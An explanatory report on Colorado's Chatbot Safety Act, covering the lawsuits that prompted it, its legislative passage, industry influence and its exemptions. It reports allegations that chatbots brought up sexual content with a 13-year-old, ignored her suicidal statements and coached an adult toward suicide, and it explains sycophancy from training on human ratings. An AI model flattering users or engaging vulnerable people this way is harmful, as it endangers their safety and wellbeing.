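# Colorado's chatbot safety law (House Bill 26-1263): protecting children and responding to suicide risk

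## The bill and the deaths that prompted it

House Bill 26-1263 is a Colorado law that requires companies running AI chatbots to protect users under 18 and to have a way of responding when a user of any age speaks of suicide or self-harm. Four legislators introduced the bill on 19 February 2026: Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey, both Democrats from Denver; Senator Iman Jodeh, a Democrat from Aurora; and Senator John Carson, a Republican from Highlands Ranch. The House accepted the Senate's amendments on 12 May and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

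The signed law is known as the Chatbot Safety Act. It was due to take effect on 12 August, provided that nobody filed a petition for a referendum, according to the final note on its cost to the state (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2026, *HB 26-1263*). Companies' main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and their annual reports to the attorney general begin on 1 July 2027. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, has been writing detailed rules, which were still an interim draft when his department held a public hearing on 26 October. Some bereaved parents asked in October for a stronger law next year (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*).

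The law places its duties on the "operator", the person or company that develops and publishes a chatbot or offers one to consumers. An operator must estimate its users' ages and tell users that they are dealing with AI. For users it knows to be minors, it must not give points or similar rewards to keep them engaged, must take technically feasible measures against sexual content, and must take reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. It must also offer minors tools to manage their privacy and account settings. For all users, it must have a protocol for referring those who speak of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text. It may not present a chatbot's output as the work of a licensed professional, and it must report each year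 on its suicide protocol. Among other differences, the February text of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), did not require operators to estimate users' ages, and it applied the protections for minors only where an operator knew or had "reasonable certainty" that a user was under 18.

### How a chatbot can go along with despair

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language when a person types or speaks to it. The act defines a "conversational AI service" as an AI system, open to the public, that primarily simulates human conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose example, which people use for homework, letters, computer code and advice. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI, where users create AI "characters" and talk to them, is well suited to that use.

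The distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is loose, because a person can confide in either just as easily. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts Colorado among twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, but Colorado's definition is based on simulated conversation rather than companionship.

Such a product runs on a language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. At each turn, the program gives the model the conversation so far, usually along with instructions from the company and a description of the character, if there is one. The model generates a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time, which the user sees as a reply. That reply becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next one.

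A chatbot can therefore reinforce the mood of a conversation. If a user has been writing about hopelessness for an hour, the model may be more likely to continue in that tone than to depart from it. Similarly, in sexual role-play with a romantic character, the model will probably continue the story and may treat the user's reluctance as part of the plot. The character's description also affects the replies, so a chatbot can bring up romance or sex before the user does. Unless the user mentions an age or the company estimates one, the model may have little information to distinguish a 13-year-old from a 40-year-old.

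Later training can make this worse. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of sample replies, and since people often prefer replies that agree with them, the adjusted model may agree too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Companies also train models to recognise distress or decline sexual requests, and they can run separate filters over what the models write. Which of these influences has the most effect can vary between conversations, so a chatbot may sometimes break its company's safety policy even if the company is sincere about it.

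### The Colorado cases

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, north of Denver, was 13 when she began talking to chatbots on Character.AI in 2023. She died by suicide that November. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes the chat logs, which law enforcement recovered from her phone, with the help of her mother, Cynthia Montoya. The chatbots had brought up sexual content without any prompting from Juliana. Montoya recalls that her daughter at first gave replies such as "I don't know" or "I'd like it if you stopped", but later looked up some of the terms and began to reciprocate. Juliana also told a different chatbot about severe mental health problems. Montoya thinks these came largely from shame about the sexual exchanges, in which she says the chatbot subjected her daughter to "extreme sexual abuse".

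The logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they cannot show why a child died. The claims about that come from her mother's reading of the logs and the family's allegations in court.

The family sued in September 2025. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* gives the case number, 1:25-cv-02907, and records three federal suits on the same Monday, two in Colorado and one in New York. The other Colorado suit concerned a 13-year-old from Weld County whom the filings do not name. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reported that the families in the two complaints alleged the chatbots had cut the children off from friends and relatives and had talked with them about sexually explicit matters. In a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, its founding attorney, Matthew Bergman, also accused Character.AI and its developers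 of knowingly designing chatbots to mimic human relationships and manipulate vulnerable children, an allegation about intent that is much harder to prove than the content of a chat log.

The defendants included Google, its parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google does not own Character.AI and has stressed that it is a separate company. But it reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire the founders, both former Google researchers, according to Michigan Public's (2024) coverage of an earlier family's lawsuit. CBS News reported that, according to the suit, the app had been downloaded more than 10 million times, and Google and Apple had until recently rated it as safe for children 12 and up. By the time of the report, it was rated "Teen" in Google's store and "17+" in Apple's.

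Character.AI settled several lawsuits in January 2026, including the Montoyas', so no court decided whether the chatbots caused Juliana's death or whether the company had acted wrongly. When the bill was introduced a few weeks later, its sponsors had chat logs, complaints and parents' testimony as evidence.

The second Colorado death was that of an adult, Austin Gordon, 40, who died by suicide in November 2025 after long use of ChatGPT. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they built a defective and dangerous product. Courthouse News reported that she filed the suit in Los Angeles County Superior Court, and *OpenAI Chatbot Coached Man To Suicide, Calif. Suit Claims* (Clough, 2026) gives the filing date as 12 January 2026.

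Gray says her son began using ChatGPT for harmless purposes in early 2023, and that it gradually became a friend and confidante, then an "unlicensed therapist", and by late 2025 "a frighteningly effective suicide coach". CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes that last phrase from the complaint. Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones, has also spoken publicly, in 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, to warn others. According to the news aggregator Particle News, OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation", said that it was reviewing the allegations, and pointed to its work with mental health clinicians and to training meant to help ChatGPT detect distress. Gordon's age, his death and the existence of the suit are established, but Gray's claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to die, or caused his death, is not. The suit was only five weeks old when the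 Colorado bill appeared.

Because Gordon was an adult, none of the law's special protections for minors would have applied to him. The suicide protocol would have applied, as would the ban on passing off a chatbot's output as a licensed professional's.

### From the cases to the bill

After Juliana died, Montoya approached Colorado lawmakers to design a law that would make chatbots safer for minors, NPR reports. Camacho credited his constituents. He told The Colorado Sun (2026) that some of them had reported that chatbots "sexually groomed" their children, who then harmed themselves. Between legislative sessions, he said, people had wanted to talk about this more than anything except the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, the state constitutional amendment that limits taxes and government revenue.

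This is a sponsor's recollection of private conversations, without names or a count, so it is better evidence of why Camacho acted than of how often such things happen. It fits what police found on Juliana's phone. Gordon's death has a weaker connection to the bill. The Colorado Sun mentioned his mother's lawsuit as background in its coverage of the bill, but the outcry Camacho described was about children.

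The other sponsors made broader claims when they announced the bill in *Bipartisan Legislation Introduced to Protect Coloradans in the Age of AI Adoption* (2026), a press release from Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy group that backed it. Mabrey spoke of technology companies profiting from the "gamification" of people's dealings with AI, and Jodeh said that the state could not "wait and see". Carson made the most definite claim, that conversational AI had been shown to encourage suicidal thoughts and to expose young users to sexually explicit content. Judging by the Colorado cases alone, the second part of his claim has stronger support than the first. The sexual content appears in recovered logs, while the allegation that a chatbot encouraged a suicide comes from a complaint that no court had tested.

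By September 2026, NPR had found at least 75 lawsuits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024 at age 14, settled with Character.AI in the same month as the Montoyas. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, is suing OpenAI. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the first such case by a state.

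One of the later suits concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died in October 2025 after forming what his family describes as a relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If that is right, he died despite receiving the kind of referral that Colorado now requires, which is a reason not to expect too much from referrals alone.

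### How many teenagers use chatbots

The best national figures on teenagers' chatbot use come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* gives those dates and notes that Pew weighted the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter did so every day. More than half of the daily users used chatbots at least several times a day.

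Most of this use is mundane. In Pew's fuller report, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. The commoner purposes, which the Pew Research Center (2026) sets out on its website, look like this:

| What US teenagers have used chatbots for | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 57% |
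| Help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% |
| Emotional support | 12% |

The 12% figure is the closest to the sponsors' worry. It represents a large number of children nationwide, but it counts those who sought or received comfort, and many of them may have benefited. It is not an estimate of how many encountered sexual content or encouragement to harm themselves. The survey was also national, so it is only a rough guide to Colorado. More of the teenagers surveyed say that AI will be good for them than say it will be bad. The range of uses makes the law harder to apply, because a teenager may confide at night in the same chatbot that helped with an essay earlier, and an operator has to restrict some conversations without spoiling the rest.

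### A statute and the rules beneath it

The legislature put the act into the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, instead of creating a new agency. The attorney general already enforces that law. In the bill as introduced, a breach of the chatbot duties was itself a deceptive trade practice, but the penalty changed before the bill passed. The attorney general's office, formally the Department of Law, got no extra money for the work. Legislative staff expected it to collect and publish the annual reports within its existing budget.

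Much of the detail will come from the rules, which have a different legal standing from the statute. Both chambers of the legislature pass a statute, and the governor ordinarily signs it. Only another law can change it, unless a court strikes it down. An official writes a rule, or regulation, under a power that a statute grants. The official publishes a draft, takes public comments, holds a hearing and then adopts a final version. Rules can bind companies much as a statute does, but they must stay within what the statute allows.

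Attorney General Weiser's power to write rules for the Chatbot Safety Act comes from the Consumer Protection Act, which lets the attorney general make the rules necessary to administer it, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The Chatbot Safety Act did not require him to write any. He decided that companies would need clearer instructions, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and filed a draft on 11 August. The draft also covers a second Colorado law, on the use of automated systems in important decisions about people, because both laws are in the same part of the Consumer Protection Act.

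The statute requires operators to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods and forbids them to wilfully disregard clear and convincing information that a user is a minor. Because this wording leaves unclear what counts as wilful disregard, the department's draft rules list factors it would consider. The legislature also deliberately left part of the annual reporting requirements open, so operators must include any additional measures of their safeguards that the attorney general decides are necessary.

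How far he may go in filling such gaps is already in dispute. The October draft rules cover both laws. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, objected that several of the draft's provisions go beyond the text the legislature enacted.

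## How the bill passed, and who supported and opposed it

House Bill 26-1263 won every vote, and the governor signed it just over three months after it was introduced. Unusually for a law that regulates companies, most of the people who testified against it were bereaved parents and child-safety campaigners, who thought it was too weak. No AI company or technology trade association testified at either public hearing.

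### The votes

A bill in Colorado goes first to a committee, which hears from the public and can propose changes. The full chamber debates the bill and any further amendments at second reading, then takes a recorded vote at third reading. The other chamber does the same. If it changes the bill, the first chamber decides whether to accept the changes and then votes on the whole bill again. The Colorado General Assembly gives these totals:

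| Date in 2026 | Stage | Vote | How the parties split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | House Business Affairs and Labor Committee | 10–3 | Eight Democrats and two Republicans for; three Republicans against |
| 21 April | House, third reading | 40–24 | Only Democrats for; all Republicans and two Democrats against |
| 5 May | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 | Three Democrats and two Republicans for |
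| 11 May | Senate, third reading | 24–11 | Members of both parties on each side |
| 12 May | House, accepting the Senate's changes | 48–16 | At least five Republicans for |
| 12 May | House, final passage | 42–22 | Possibly along party lines |

Two House Republicans, Max Brooks and Ryan Gonzalez, voted for the bill in committee, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026), but less than four weeks later every Republican in the House opposed it. Two Democrats, Kyle Brown of Louisville and Jacque Phillips of Thornton, also opposed it, according to the Denver Gazette's *Colorado legislature pushes AI rules targeting health care, therapy and chatbots* (2026).

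The Senate was more mixed. In committee, Republicans Marc Catlin and Larry Liston voted with the three Democrats, according to the Colorado General Assembly. On the floor, the bill got 24 votes in a chamber with 23 Democrats. *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), a Denver Post story carried by the Miami Herald, reported opposition from both parties, so at least two Republicans must have voted for the bill, presumably including its sponsor, John Carson.

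On 12 May, 48 House members voted to accept the Senate's changes, five more than the number of House Democrats. Several of the 48 then voted against the bill itself, perhaps because they thought the changes improved a bill they still disliked. The final vote, 42–22, could have been a party-line vote with one Democrat absent, or a few members of each party could have crossed over.

The bill reached the Senate on 4 May, nearly two weeks after the House passed it, and had its committee hearing the next day. Senators amended it further on the floor on 8 May, near the end of the session, and the House accepted the changes the day after the Senate's final vote. Some of the most important differences between the April bill and the signed act date from that week.

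### Who testified, and what they wanted

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) for the House hearing, and the equivalent Colorado General Assembly summary for the Senate hearing, list the witnesses and their positions. These are the main organisations, with a dash where one sent nobody:

| Organisation | House, 26 March | Senate, 5 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Rising | Against | Against |
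| National Parents Union | Against | Against |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | – | Against |
| Parents Rise | – | Against |
| Social Media Victims Law Center | – | Against |
| Colorado Department of Law (the attorney general's office) | Amend | – |
| Colorado Hospital Association | Amend | – |
| Colorado Bankers Association | Amend | – |
| Children's Hospital Colorado | – | Amend |
| Kempe Foundation | Amend | Amend |
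| Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs | Amend | For |
| Healthier Colorado | For | For |
| Colorado PTA | For | For |
| Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault | For | For |
| Colorado Consumer Health Initiative | For | For |
| Transparency Coalition | For | – |
| Children and Screens | Neutral | – |

Cynthia Montoya testified against the bill at both hearings, although she had asked lawmakers for a chatbot law after her daughter Juliana's death. She said Juliana told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts more than 50 times and that it never urged her to talk to a trusted adult. That account appears in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies.

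Lori Schott, who testified in the Senate for Parents Rise, lost her 18-year-old daughter, Annalee, to suicide in 2020. Annalee died before ChatGPT existed, and Wilson reports that she had become addicted to social media, though The Denver Gazette places Schott among parents whose children had talked with chatbots. Her case is evidence about social media companies, and it helps explain why some of the parents trusted companies' own judgement so little.

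The Schotts objected to the bill in a letter that their state senator, Byron Pelton, a Republican from Sterling, read to the Senate in tears. They argued that the bill would shield companies from liability, let them regulate themselves and give parents "a false sense of safety". They also complained that technology companies had helped to write it while grieving families were "left outside the door". The Social Media Victims Law Center, whose founder spoke for the families in the 2025 lawsuits, also had a professional interest, because the bill did not let injured families sue under it themselves.

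Healthier Colorado, which led the campaign for the bill, thought a modest law was much better than none. Its policy manager, Alexis Alltop, said no existing law required chatbot operators to protect their users, and that the state had waited ten years to start regulating social media. The Denver Gazette's *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances* reports that Alltop called the bill a starting point that lawmakers might need to revisit. Elise Khong, a 15-year-old student at the Denver School of the Arts, testified for the bill twice. She said a student under academic stress could come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, and might then find it harder to reach out to friends or family.

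The two camps therefore agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a weak law would help. Alltop hoped the law would be a base for stronger ones, but a modest law can also use up the legislature's interest in the subject. *Six states, one playbook*, a March article from the AI policy news site Transformer, quotes Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, making that argument about a similar bill in Hawaii. He warned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while minors remained unprotected. Colorado will test his prediction, because both camps say they want the legislature to return to the subject in 2027.

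Several witnesses, including Jefferey Riester for the attorney general's office and Michelle Gelroth for the Colorado Hospital Association, took neither side and asked for amendments. The official summaries list positions but not arguments, so they don't show what Riester and Gelroth wanted changed. Attorney General Phil Weiser's later decision to write clarifying rules suggests that vague wording may have been one of his office's concerns. The Boys & Girls Clubs asked for amendments in March but supported the bill in May, perhaps because the House's changes satisfied them. The Kempe Foundation, which works to prevent child abuse, and Children's Hospital Colorado still wanted amendments in May.

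### The amendments that failed

Both committees adopted the amendments put to them without objection, but legislators argued on the floor. In the House debate on 20 April, amendments from Camacho and Mabrey passed and all Republican amendments failed, according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*.

Brandi Bradley, a Republican from Littleton, proposed banning "grooming behavior" by chatbots. Her amendment, L.011 (Colorado General Assembly, *House Floor Amendment*, 2026), defined grooming as a pattern of interaction that builds trust with a minor to increase dependence. Its examples were mirroring emotional language, encouraging secrecy, escalating intimacy and discouraging real-world relationships. Bradley argued that without clear definitions, one company might install strong protections while another did the bare minimum and still claimed to comply.

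Her examples are useful because an investigator could look for them in a chat log. But the definition also depended on purpose, and it is hard to say what purpose a language model has when it continues a conversation. Chatbots mirror users' emotional language by default, even in harmless conversations, so a strict ban might have covered a good deal of ordinary sympathy. Mabrey said he was willing to discuss the grooming language once the bill reached the Senate. The signed act does not use the term "grooming", although its provision on isolation from real-world support covers some of the same conduct.

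Chris Richardson, a Republican who had voted against the bill in committee, proposed a narrower ban. His amendment, L.015, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, would have barred operators from letting a chatbot encourage a minor to withhold information from a parent, guardian or trusted adult. After it failed, Representative Slaugh tried to reverse the decision with a motion that forces a recorded vote. The motion, H.001 (Colorado General Assembly, *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole*, 2026), lost 23 to 40. The House had only 22 Republicans, so at least one Democrat must have voted for it.

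Richardson also wanted operators to keep records of conversations that they had flagged as violating the law. According to the Colorado General Assembly, L.013 would have required them to keep these records for at least two years, subject to privacy protections, and give them to the attorney general on request. In the Montoyas' case, the chat logs survived on Juliana's phone, but investigators cannot count on that, and L.013 would have given the attorney general a second source. However, operators would have had to store some of the most private things that children write for at least two years, under a law that also gives minors tools to protect their privacy. Two further amendments, L.016 and L.017, failed on the same day.

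L.011 and L.015 would both have prohibited operators from allowing a certain result, while the sponsors preferred to require operators to try to prevent it. The House adopted the sponsors' amendment, L.008, which changed the standard for preventing sexual content from "reasonable" to "technically feasible" measures, according to the text from the Colorado General Assembly. Camacho had told the House that some of the sponsors' amendments would raise the bill's standards, and Mabrey offered this one in response to Bradley. The parents saw it as a concession to the companies, and it became their main complaint.

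### The Senate debate

Some of the sharpest criticism in the Senate came from Dylan Roberts, a Democrat from Frisco, who said that amendments removing parts of the bill had made it "meaningless" and that it would let technology companies write their own rules. Lisa Frizell, a Republican from Castle Rock, called the harm to children "extraordinary" but thought the bill let the companies avoid responsibility. She said that if a company could not control software it had created, there was a much bigger problem. Matt Ball, a Democrat from Denver, replied that the bill was imperfect but far better than current law, which had nothing on the subject. The Denver Gazette reported all three speeches.

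These speeches and the Republican amendments in the House suggest that many of the votes against the bill came from members who wanted a stronger one. They do not explain every vote against it, since a legislator who dislikes any regulation of technology could have voted the same way without making a speech.

Kyle Mullica, a Democrat from Thornton who represents Montoya, tried to meet some of her objections. The Senate adopted his amendment requiring a chatbot to shut down a conversation that turned sexual, even if the chatbot had raised the subject without prompting. The addition matters because chatbots did raise it unprompted in the conversations logged on Juliana's phone. Mullica also voted for a failed attempt to address the phrase "technically feasible". This was almost certainly L.025, the only defeated Senate amendment on the legislature's list.

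In a statement on 10 May, the night before the Senate's final vote, Montoya said the language was still "very loose" and that companies would use the same loopholes. Mullica said he was sorry she felt that way, but that legislators should not "sit idly by" in the meantime, the Miami Herald reported.

### Google's part in the drafting

By May the Tech Oversight Project was calling the law "a bill written by Google lobbyists". It attributed this view to parents and advocates and cited no document to support it. Montoya likewise said that technology companies had "undoubtedly" made the law behind the scenes. There is good evidence that companies helped shape the bill, but weaker evidence that one of them wrote it.

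The sponsors were open about the companies' involvement. Camacho told The Colorado Sun in February that the sponsors had worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably carry out. He also said the bill took parts from laws in California, Maine and New York. At that time, nobody had registered to lobby against it. Google and Microsoft did not answer the newspaper's requests for comment, and the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, had not taken a position.

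Transformer compared Colorado's bill with similar ones in Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that were part of another service. The six also restricted injured people's ability to sue and were carefully worded about when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the provisions on minors a "technical loophole", but he testified for the Colorado bill later that month.

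Transformer's article shows that Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. For Colorado, the article says only that industry in general was outspoken in support. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the six bills. This is plausible, because the same exemptions appeared in distant states within a few weeks. But legislators often copy from each other, and Camacho said that he and his colleagues had done so. Google and the six bills' sponsors did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and Google's role in them.

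Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer he had not seen a model bill. He said Google worked with lawmakers provision by provision and was "consistent on what they want to see". This approach could produce similar bills in several states without a common draft. Some safety advocates considered Hawaii's wording on minors a loophole, but his group thought it was too strict because it might force companies to check users' ages or collect more data about them.

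NPR returned to the subject in September with *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. Wilson summarises its finding on Colorado more cautiously, saying that Google played "a role in shaping" the bill. Such influence falls well short of writing the bill, and it is consistent with what the sponsors said in February. Healthier Colorado responded in October that the bill came from an "extensive and diverse stakeholder process" involving mental health providers, technology companies and teenage advocates. The group added that it had pushed for more than the governor signed.

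The legislature's changes are also mixed evidence of industry influence. If Google did supply some of the original text, the legislature changed part of it. The signed act still exempts some embedded chatbots and still gives families no right to sue under it, but it requires operators to estimate their users' ages. The February bill did not require this, and the Chamber of Progress is unlikely to have requested it. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, known as L.019, the exemption did not cover features of social media platforms, so Meta could not have relied on it for a chatbot inside Instagram.

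### The governor's signature

Montoya and her allies asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, though she told the Tech Oversight Project that she was "not optimistic". Polis had vetoed a child-safety bill in 2025 because of concerns about privacy and innovation. That bill would have required social media companies to take down accounts that sexually exploited minors or sold guns or drugs. His reasons for that veto were little help to the parents, who wanted him to reject the chatbot bill because it demanded too little of companies.

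Governor Polis had said little about the bill. In February he told The Colorado Sun that he was unfamiliar with it, and that access to AI could be constructive "for people who use it the right way". The legislature sent him the final bill on 28 May and he signed it the next day. Students and community organisations that had campaigned for the bill joined him at the signing, according to Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026).

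The Denver Post's story on the signing, published in the Miami Herald as *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*, quotes Camacho and Jodeh but doesn't include an explanation from Polis. One likely reason he signed the bill is that it gave him little reason to worry about innovation. Its sponsors had consulted the companies, and Camacho thought the companies could comply in Colorado without changing how they operated elsewhere. A veto would also have left the state without its own chatbot safety law until at least the following year.

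### Plans to amend the law in 2027

The parents resumed their campaign on 13 October, when Blue Rising brought several of them together before a symposium on young people's safety online. They object mainly to the phrase "technically feasible". Schott called it "two words that gave Big Tech a get-out-of-jail card" and said they would do everything they could to change the bill's language, and possibly add further bills. Montoya asked for a framework that would develop with the technology. Wilson reports that Blue Rising also wants the legislature to revive the social media bill that Polis vetoed.

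The law's supporters are open to changing it, at least in principle. During the session, the sponsors defended the disputed wording by comparing it with existing duties on landlords and on companies that hold consumer data, but said they were willing to work on it in later years. When the bill passed, Jodeh said she looked forward to further legislation as the technology changed (Healthier Colorado, *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk*, 2026). Healthier Colorado calls the law a foundation it intends to build on. None of them has promised to give up the phrase "technically feasible", and Healthier Colorado maintains that it already leaves companies no discretion.

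The parents had also put their hopes in the November election for Polis's successor. Weiser, the attorney general and Democratic candidate, stood beside them at the October event. Polls at the time favoured the Democrats by 12 points. The parents pointed to his record on social media, including his work on a $17 billion settlement with Meta. Weiser was sympathetic, saying that "we've got to do something" about young people who feel disconnected and lonely, but this did not commit him to any particular wording.

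The parents lost in the legislature in 2026. Richardson's proposed ban on encouraging secrecy lost by 17 votes in the House, and the attempt to deal with the phrase "technically feasible" failed in the Senate. A friendlier governor would mainly remove the risk of a veto. To do better in 2027, the parents will need more votes in both chambers or an agreement with the sponsors before the bill reaches the floor. Voters chose a new House in November, so some of the members who rejected the stronger amendments may no longer be there.

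Colorado will also get a new attorney general soon after companies' main duties begin on 1 January, because Weiser did not run for another term in that office. His successor will enforce the law and the rules that Weiser's department has been drafting. The new legislature also meets in January, and companies will have to comply with the law's current wording while legislators debate whether to replace it.

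## Which chatbots the law covers and which it exempts

A company has duties under the Chatbot Safety Act only if it is the "operator" of a "conversational artificial intelligence service". The act defines such a service broadly but exempts at least twelve kinds of product. The act's duties, including the suicide protocol, do not apply to the companies behind exempt products.

### The definition of a service

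The signed act defines a conversational AI service as an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. This definition is broad enough to include a homework helper. Tobey and colleagues write that most of the twelve states with chatbot safety laws limit them to chatbots with humanlike traits that sustain a relationship over several conversations, and they put Colorado among the exceptions.

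In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's office defines "accessible to the general public" to include free services, services that require people to sign up, and paid subscriptions. The definition excludes systems that an organisation gives only to its own workforce through restricted logins. A chatbot that a university offers only to its students falls between the two, since students are not a workforce but the public cannot use it.

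The most important word in the definition is "primarily," which the August draft does not define. A photo editor or spreadsheet that accepts typed instructions in ordinary language and replies in kind is still primarily for editing photos or doing calculations, so it should be outside the definition. ChatGPT is probably covered, because the definition concerns what the system does, not why people use it, and ChatGPT does almost everything by simulating conversation. OpenAI could argue that people mostly use it to find information or write things, and that conversation is only the means. But legislators would hardly have needed to exempt customer service chatbots if a practical purpose were enough to escape the definition.

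The April version of *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) adds the word "adaptive," which is missing from the February bill of the same title. The word probably excludes recorded telephone menus and programs that return fixed answers. A language model's output is adaptive in any ordinary sense of the word, because the model writes each reply in response to the conversation so far.

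### Who counts as the operator

Legislators rewrote the definition of "operator" twice. In February it meant a person who "develops and makes publicly available" a service. A company that licensed a finished chatbot and put its own name on it could have argued that it was not covered because it had developed nothing. In April, House amendment L.008, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, removed the reference to development and applied to any business or other entity that made a service publicly available or controlled access to it. "Controls access" might have covered a public library that gave its members logins.

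The Senate settled on its definition of an operator in L.019, the committee amendment of 5 May. Under that text, an operator either develops a service and makes it publicly available or offers one to a consumer. The official summary of the signed act has the same two categories.

If one company builds a chatbot and a second sells it as an app under its own name, the second is an operator because it offers the chatbot to consumers. The first may also be an operator, because under the August draft a developer can make a service publicly available by selling or licensing it to a third party. Both companies could then owe the same duties for the same conversations. The draft has a rule on how such companies should share information, but it applies only to Colorado's other AI law, which covers automated decisions about people.

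The February bill had a clause apparently meant to protect companies that supply only the underlying language model from liability for chatbots that other companies built. The House version had no such clause, but a supplier can still try to rely on the exemption for products aimed at developers.

App stores and search engines are not operators "solely because" they provide access to a chatbot. Both the February and April versions included this exclusion, and L.019 did not change it. Apple therefore does not take on Character.AI's duties by listing the app in its store. The exclusion does not cover a search company that runs its own chatbot.

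### Exemptions for business, shopping and other limited tools

The bill had six exemptions in February, eleven when the House passed it, and twelve after the Senate committee amended it. The August draft rules quote five of the twelve from the signed act, with the same numbering as in the committee's version, so the list probably changed little before it reached the governor. However, senators adopted four more amendments on the floor on 8 May, which may have changed the exact wording of the other seven.

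In the August draft, Rule 8 lists what the department would consider when a company claims an exemption. That rule has probably become Rule 9, because Crenshaw's comment on the interim draft of 6 October cites Rule 8 for people's rights to see and correct data behind automated decisions, which Rule 7 covered in August. Crenshaw also credits the department with several constructive revisions in October, so the August factors are a guide to its thinking but may not be its current wording.

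#### Business and developer tools

Three exemptions cover tools for work. The first is for products primarily designed and marketed for developers or researchers, the second is for products that a business uses solely for internal purposes, and the third is for products primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses. The third exemption had no further limit in February, but the House restricted it to products for business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research, training and technical assistance.

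Under the August draft, the department would consider whether any consumer can generally access the product's interface, whether the company markets the product mainly to businesses, and whether it is designed around the business functions it serves. An office edition of a chatbot could meet this test even if the consumer edition, which runs on the same model, does not. A company could not exempt its consumer app just by calling it a productivity tool.

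#### Shopping and customer service

The House added an exemption for products primarily designed to help with commerce, including recommendations, orders, payments, returns and customer support. The exemption would be useful to banks as well as shops.

This exemption applies regardless of what the chatbot can say. A shop's chatbot may run on a general language model that can talk about almost anything, and a customer could tell it about thoughts of suicide. If the chatbot is designed primarily for shopping, the act does not require the company to refer that customer to a crisis service.

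#### Narrow-topic chatbots

The February bill exempted any product designed to give outputs on "a narrow and discrete topic". A company might have claimed the exemption by calling sex or loneliness a narrow topic, so amendment L.008 also required that an exempt chatbot be unable to generate sexually explicit material or to "maintain dialogue" about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026), a data privacy think tank, asked the department in July to clarify this exemption. The August draft ties it to "a bounded task", such as answering a billing question, scheduling an appointment or giving an update on a purchase. Chatbots that work from menus, buttons or fixed rules can qualify if they meet the conditions on sex and self-harm.

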